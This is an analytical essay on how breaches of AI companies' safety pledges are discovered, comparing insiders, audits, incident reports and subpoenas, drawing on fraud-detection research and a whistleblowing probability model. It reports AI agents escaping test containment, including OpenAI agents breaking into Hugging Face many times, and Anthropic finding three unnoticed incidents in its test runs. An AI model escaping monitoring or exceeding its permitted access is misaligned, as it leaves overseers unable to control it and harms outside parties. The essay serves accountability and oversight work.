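Anthropic then had a model search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company had published a risk report in February, while the filters were still off, without considering the platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

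Before publishing a report in August, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft omitted or misrepresented anything. The 24-minute review found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. This is better than no check, but Anthropic built the reviewer and chose what to ask it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can now demand an outside review but had not done so.

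*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, welcomes these risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Self-reporting can also depend on outside prompting. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents that had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that Anthropic did not fully answer whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it beforehand.

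### The thirteen cases

The table gives the year of each breach and whoever first brought it to public attention.

| Company and pledge | Type | First revealed by | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022: safety board to review models before release | Hidden | A former OpenAI employee | Test in India confirmed; breach arguable |
| OpenAI, 2023–24: 20 percent of compute for Superalignment | Hidden | Insiders | Shortfall well sourced; terms of the pledge unclear |
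| OpenAI, 2024: rigorous testing of GPT-4o | Hidden | Insiders | One-week test confirmed; breach disputed |
| Anthropic, 2024: schedule and methods for evaluations | Hidden | Anthropic | Admitted |
| Anthropic, 2025–26: filters against biological weapons | Hidden | Anthropic | Gap admitted |
| OpenAI, 2026: monitoring and containing models during tests | Hidden | Hugging Face, the victim | California is suing |
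| Google, 2025: safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visible | Journalists and critics | Late; Google denies a breach |
| xAI, 2025: final safety framework by May 10 | Visible | The Midas Project | Clear |
| xAI, 2025: disclosure of Grok 4's capabilities | Visible | Journalists and critics | No report at release |
| xAI, 2025: no release of models that lie too often | Visible | The Midas Project | xAI says the limit did not apply |
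| Google, 2026: new evaluations for Deep Think | Partly visible | The Midas Project | Google says it ran them |
| OpenAI, 2026: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Visible | The Midas Project | OpenAI denies a breach |
| Anthropic, 2026: risk discussion of Claude Mythos | Visible | Forum users | Depends on the wording |

Insiders revealed half of the hidden breaches and none of the visible ones. That makes sense, because an employee has little reason to risk a job over a missing document that anyone can notice. All three insider disclosures reached the public through the press or social media, and American AI whistleblower laws do not protect disclosures made that way.

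The table can't include breaches that nobody has found, so it doesn't show that insiders reveal half of all hidden breaches. The missing breaches are probably the ones that companies hid best or that employees were most afraid to mention. The actual proportion could be far lower than half if most hidden breaches stay hidden, or higher if employees have sent confidential reports to regulators.

The result also depends on what counts as one breach. The Hugging Face break-in has one row, but according to California's complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times and publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If each incident had its own row, OpenAI and the Attorney General would appear to have revealed nearly all the breaches, leaving almost none to insiders.

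Press sources are hard to classify too. "People familiar with the matter" may be current staff, former staff, investors or employees of a partner company. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but his allegation was about Microsoft and he had heard it from others. Readers may also misjudge whether a story began with an employee's phone call, a document sent by mistake or a reporter's persistence.

The table also depends on who looked for breaches. The Midas Project supplied four rows, so its choice of companies and policies matters a great deal. Anthropic has two rows because it published its failures, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company would look better in a table like this if it disclosed none of its failures.

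### What research on fraud has found

Researchers have studied the detection of corporate fraud for much longer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases mainly from shareholder lawsuits and traced who first revealed each fraud. No group revealed as many as a fifth of the frauds. Employees revealed 17 percent, more than the media or industry regulators (13 percent each), auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent).

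Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds where they could expect a reward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, because the government pays for so much of it. Employees revealed 41 percent of the health care frauds in the study, compared with 14 percent in industries where such rewards were not generally available. Health care companies differ from others in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed as a result of speaking up.

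The 2010 study covers only frauds that somebody detected. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the same economists estimated what share of all frauds is detected. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors and drew unusual scrutiny to them. If fraud was equally common at former Andersen clients and other companies, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud in the first group, then the share of frauds normally detected is the rate of exposure at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. This gave about one third. The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so the true share is likely to be lower.

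Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI pledges. The Hugging Face break-in was a similar shock in one respect, because Anthropic found three incidents of its own once it had a reason to search. But the break-in affected all the large developers at once, so there is no group of companies under normal scrutiny to compare them with.

*Occupational Fraud 2024*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of its members, covers 1,921 cases they investigated in 138 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, about three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. External audits uncovered 3 percent. Just over half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly 22 percent of the cases, not far from the 17 percent in Dyck, Morse and Zingales. The survey isn't a random sample, and most of its cases involve people stealing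 from their own employer. Employers want to hear about such theft, but an AI company may not want to hear that it broke a pledge.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies made through one large hotline provider in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies that received more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements, perhaps because their managers heard about problems while they could still fix them. The study can't prove that the reports caused the better outcomes, since well-run companies may simply have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. But it does suggest that an AI company should not take much comfort from receiving no reports on its safety hotline.

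Broken AI pledges differ from fraud in ways that affect how often they come to light. Fraud victims want their money back, and investors can profit from exposing fraud by betting that the company's shares will fall. A skipped safety test has no victim until something goes wrong, and unlike fraud it may be lawful and leave no paper trail. These differences suggest that people discover a smaller share of hidden breaches than of frauds. On the other hand, AI companies publish their pledges, so outsiders know what to check, whereas companies committing fraud don't publish honest accounts for comparison.

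### The number of people who know

A simple model helps show what whistleblower protection can and can't change. Suppose *n* people know about a breach, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it while the report would still be useful. They all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the breach becomes known with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People who know | *p* = 2 percent | *p* = 4 percent | *p* = 10 percent |
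|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 percent | 18 percent | 41 percent |
| 20 | 33 percent | 56 percent | 88 percent |
| 50 | 64 percent | 87 percent | 99 percent |

These values of *p* are illustrations, because nobody has measured the real one. Protections such as legal immunity, anonymous channels and cash awards somewhat raise *p*, the chance that a given person will speak. Secrecy lowers *n*, the number of people who know. A company that confines test results to a small team or gives each group only part of the picture can cancel the effect of a good law without threatening anyone. If a new law doubles *p* from 2 to 4 percent and the company halves *n* from 50 to 25, the chance of exposure stays at about 64 percent.

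A company may have good reasons for secrecy, since the restrictions that can hide a breach also protect dangerous information from spies. But whistleblower protections alone do little when only five people know about a breach. For it to have an even chance of becoming known, each of them would need a 13 percent chance of reporting it.

It is also easy to overestimate *n*. A person counts only if they know what the company promised and what it did, and realize that the two don't match. Hundreds of people may have used Anthropic's feedback platforms without knowing that the filters were supposed to be on. The engineers who created the setting may not have known that it was in use there. Until someone put the facts together, *n* may have been zero, in which case no whistleblower law could have helped.

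The assumption that people decide independently is the weakest part of the model. Colleagues have the same managers, read the same news and see what happens to one another. Suppose that at half of all companies each employee has a 4 percent chance of reporting, while at the other half everyone is too frightened to speak. The average is still 2 percent. But with 50 people who know of the breach, the chance of exposure falls from 64 to about 44 percent, while with five it hardly changes, from 10 to 9 percent. Shared fear removes much of the advantage of a large group. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 could have lowered *p* for everyone who remained.

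Each person may also assume that someone else will report, so that *p* falls as *n* rises. An early report can instead encourage others to come forward. That doesn't change the chance of a first report, but it makes the breach easier to prove, as when six people gave Fortune similar accounts of the Superalignment team's shortage of compute.

In the model, every report also makes the breach known. But when two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring in the spring of 2026, the public heard nothing until September. If only half of all reports reach someone who acts on them, the numbers in the table shrink considerably.

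### The case for relying on insiders

Insiders can spot a rushed test that the records show as complete, and they can speak up in time for it to be run properly before the release. They also know who decided to go ahead.

Some failures of judgement leave almost nothing for an auditor to find. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has written that its old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher, who quotes him, notes that he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. But if that pressure had changed a conclusion at Anthropic or elsewhere, the documents would probably still have looked reasonable, though someone who took part in the discussion might have known better.

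Insiders can also report on promises that no official is responsible for checking. Neither an audit of a safety framework nor an incident report would have covered OpenAI's pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team. In the research on fraud, employees also exposed more cases than auditors or the SEC did, despite the risks they ran.

### The case for audits, incident reports and subpoenas

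Audits don't depend on an insider being willing to report a breach. If five people know about a breach and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent. Adding an audit with a 50 percent chance of finding the breach raises that to about 55 percent. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) already commits the company to a third-party review about once a year. That review will check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

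Auditors are also better suited to checking pledges than the fraud figures imply. External auditors of company accounts search a huge number of transactions, some deliberately disguised, for errors. An auditor of a safety framework can take a short list of promised tests and ask for each result, and a manager who skipped a test to save time may not have forged any records. Outside specialists can also test a company's monitoring by trying to get past it with the company's permission.

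An audit can find a breach that nobody knows about, though this depends on where the auditor looks. Anthropic left its feedback platforms out of its risk report, and an auditor who started from that report might have left them out too.

Another weakness of audits is that they measure a company against rules it wrote for itself. Gallagher points out that Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and that this document is much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework. Gallagher would have independent experts write the standards, as they do in accounting. The thin framework also weakens whistleblowing, because an employee who reports a breach of the voluntary policy may not be reporting a violation of law.

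Mandatory incident reports reveal information that a company might otherwise keep to itself. But they apply only after something has happened, so a skipped test that did no harm would never appear in one. The company must also know about the incident. OpenAI, for example, learned of its agents' break-in from Hugging Face. Even after OpenAI knew, California's emergency office decided that the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report.

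Subpoenas can produce facts that nobody has volunteered, but a company can respond to a broad request by handing over very little, as California says OpenAI did. A request for a particular email or test log is much harder to evade.

An insider can make these official methods more effective by telling investigators where to look. Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde compared American cases with and without an employee whistleblower in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018). When whistleblowers were involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies paid larger penalties and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. Some of the difference may arise because whistleblowers are drawn to the worst cases, but the faster start is consistent with whistleblowers saving investigators time.

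A specific tip can help a company contain a breach quickly, as an incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks when someone outside Anthropic tipped the company off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.
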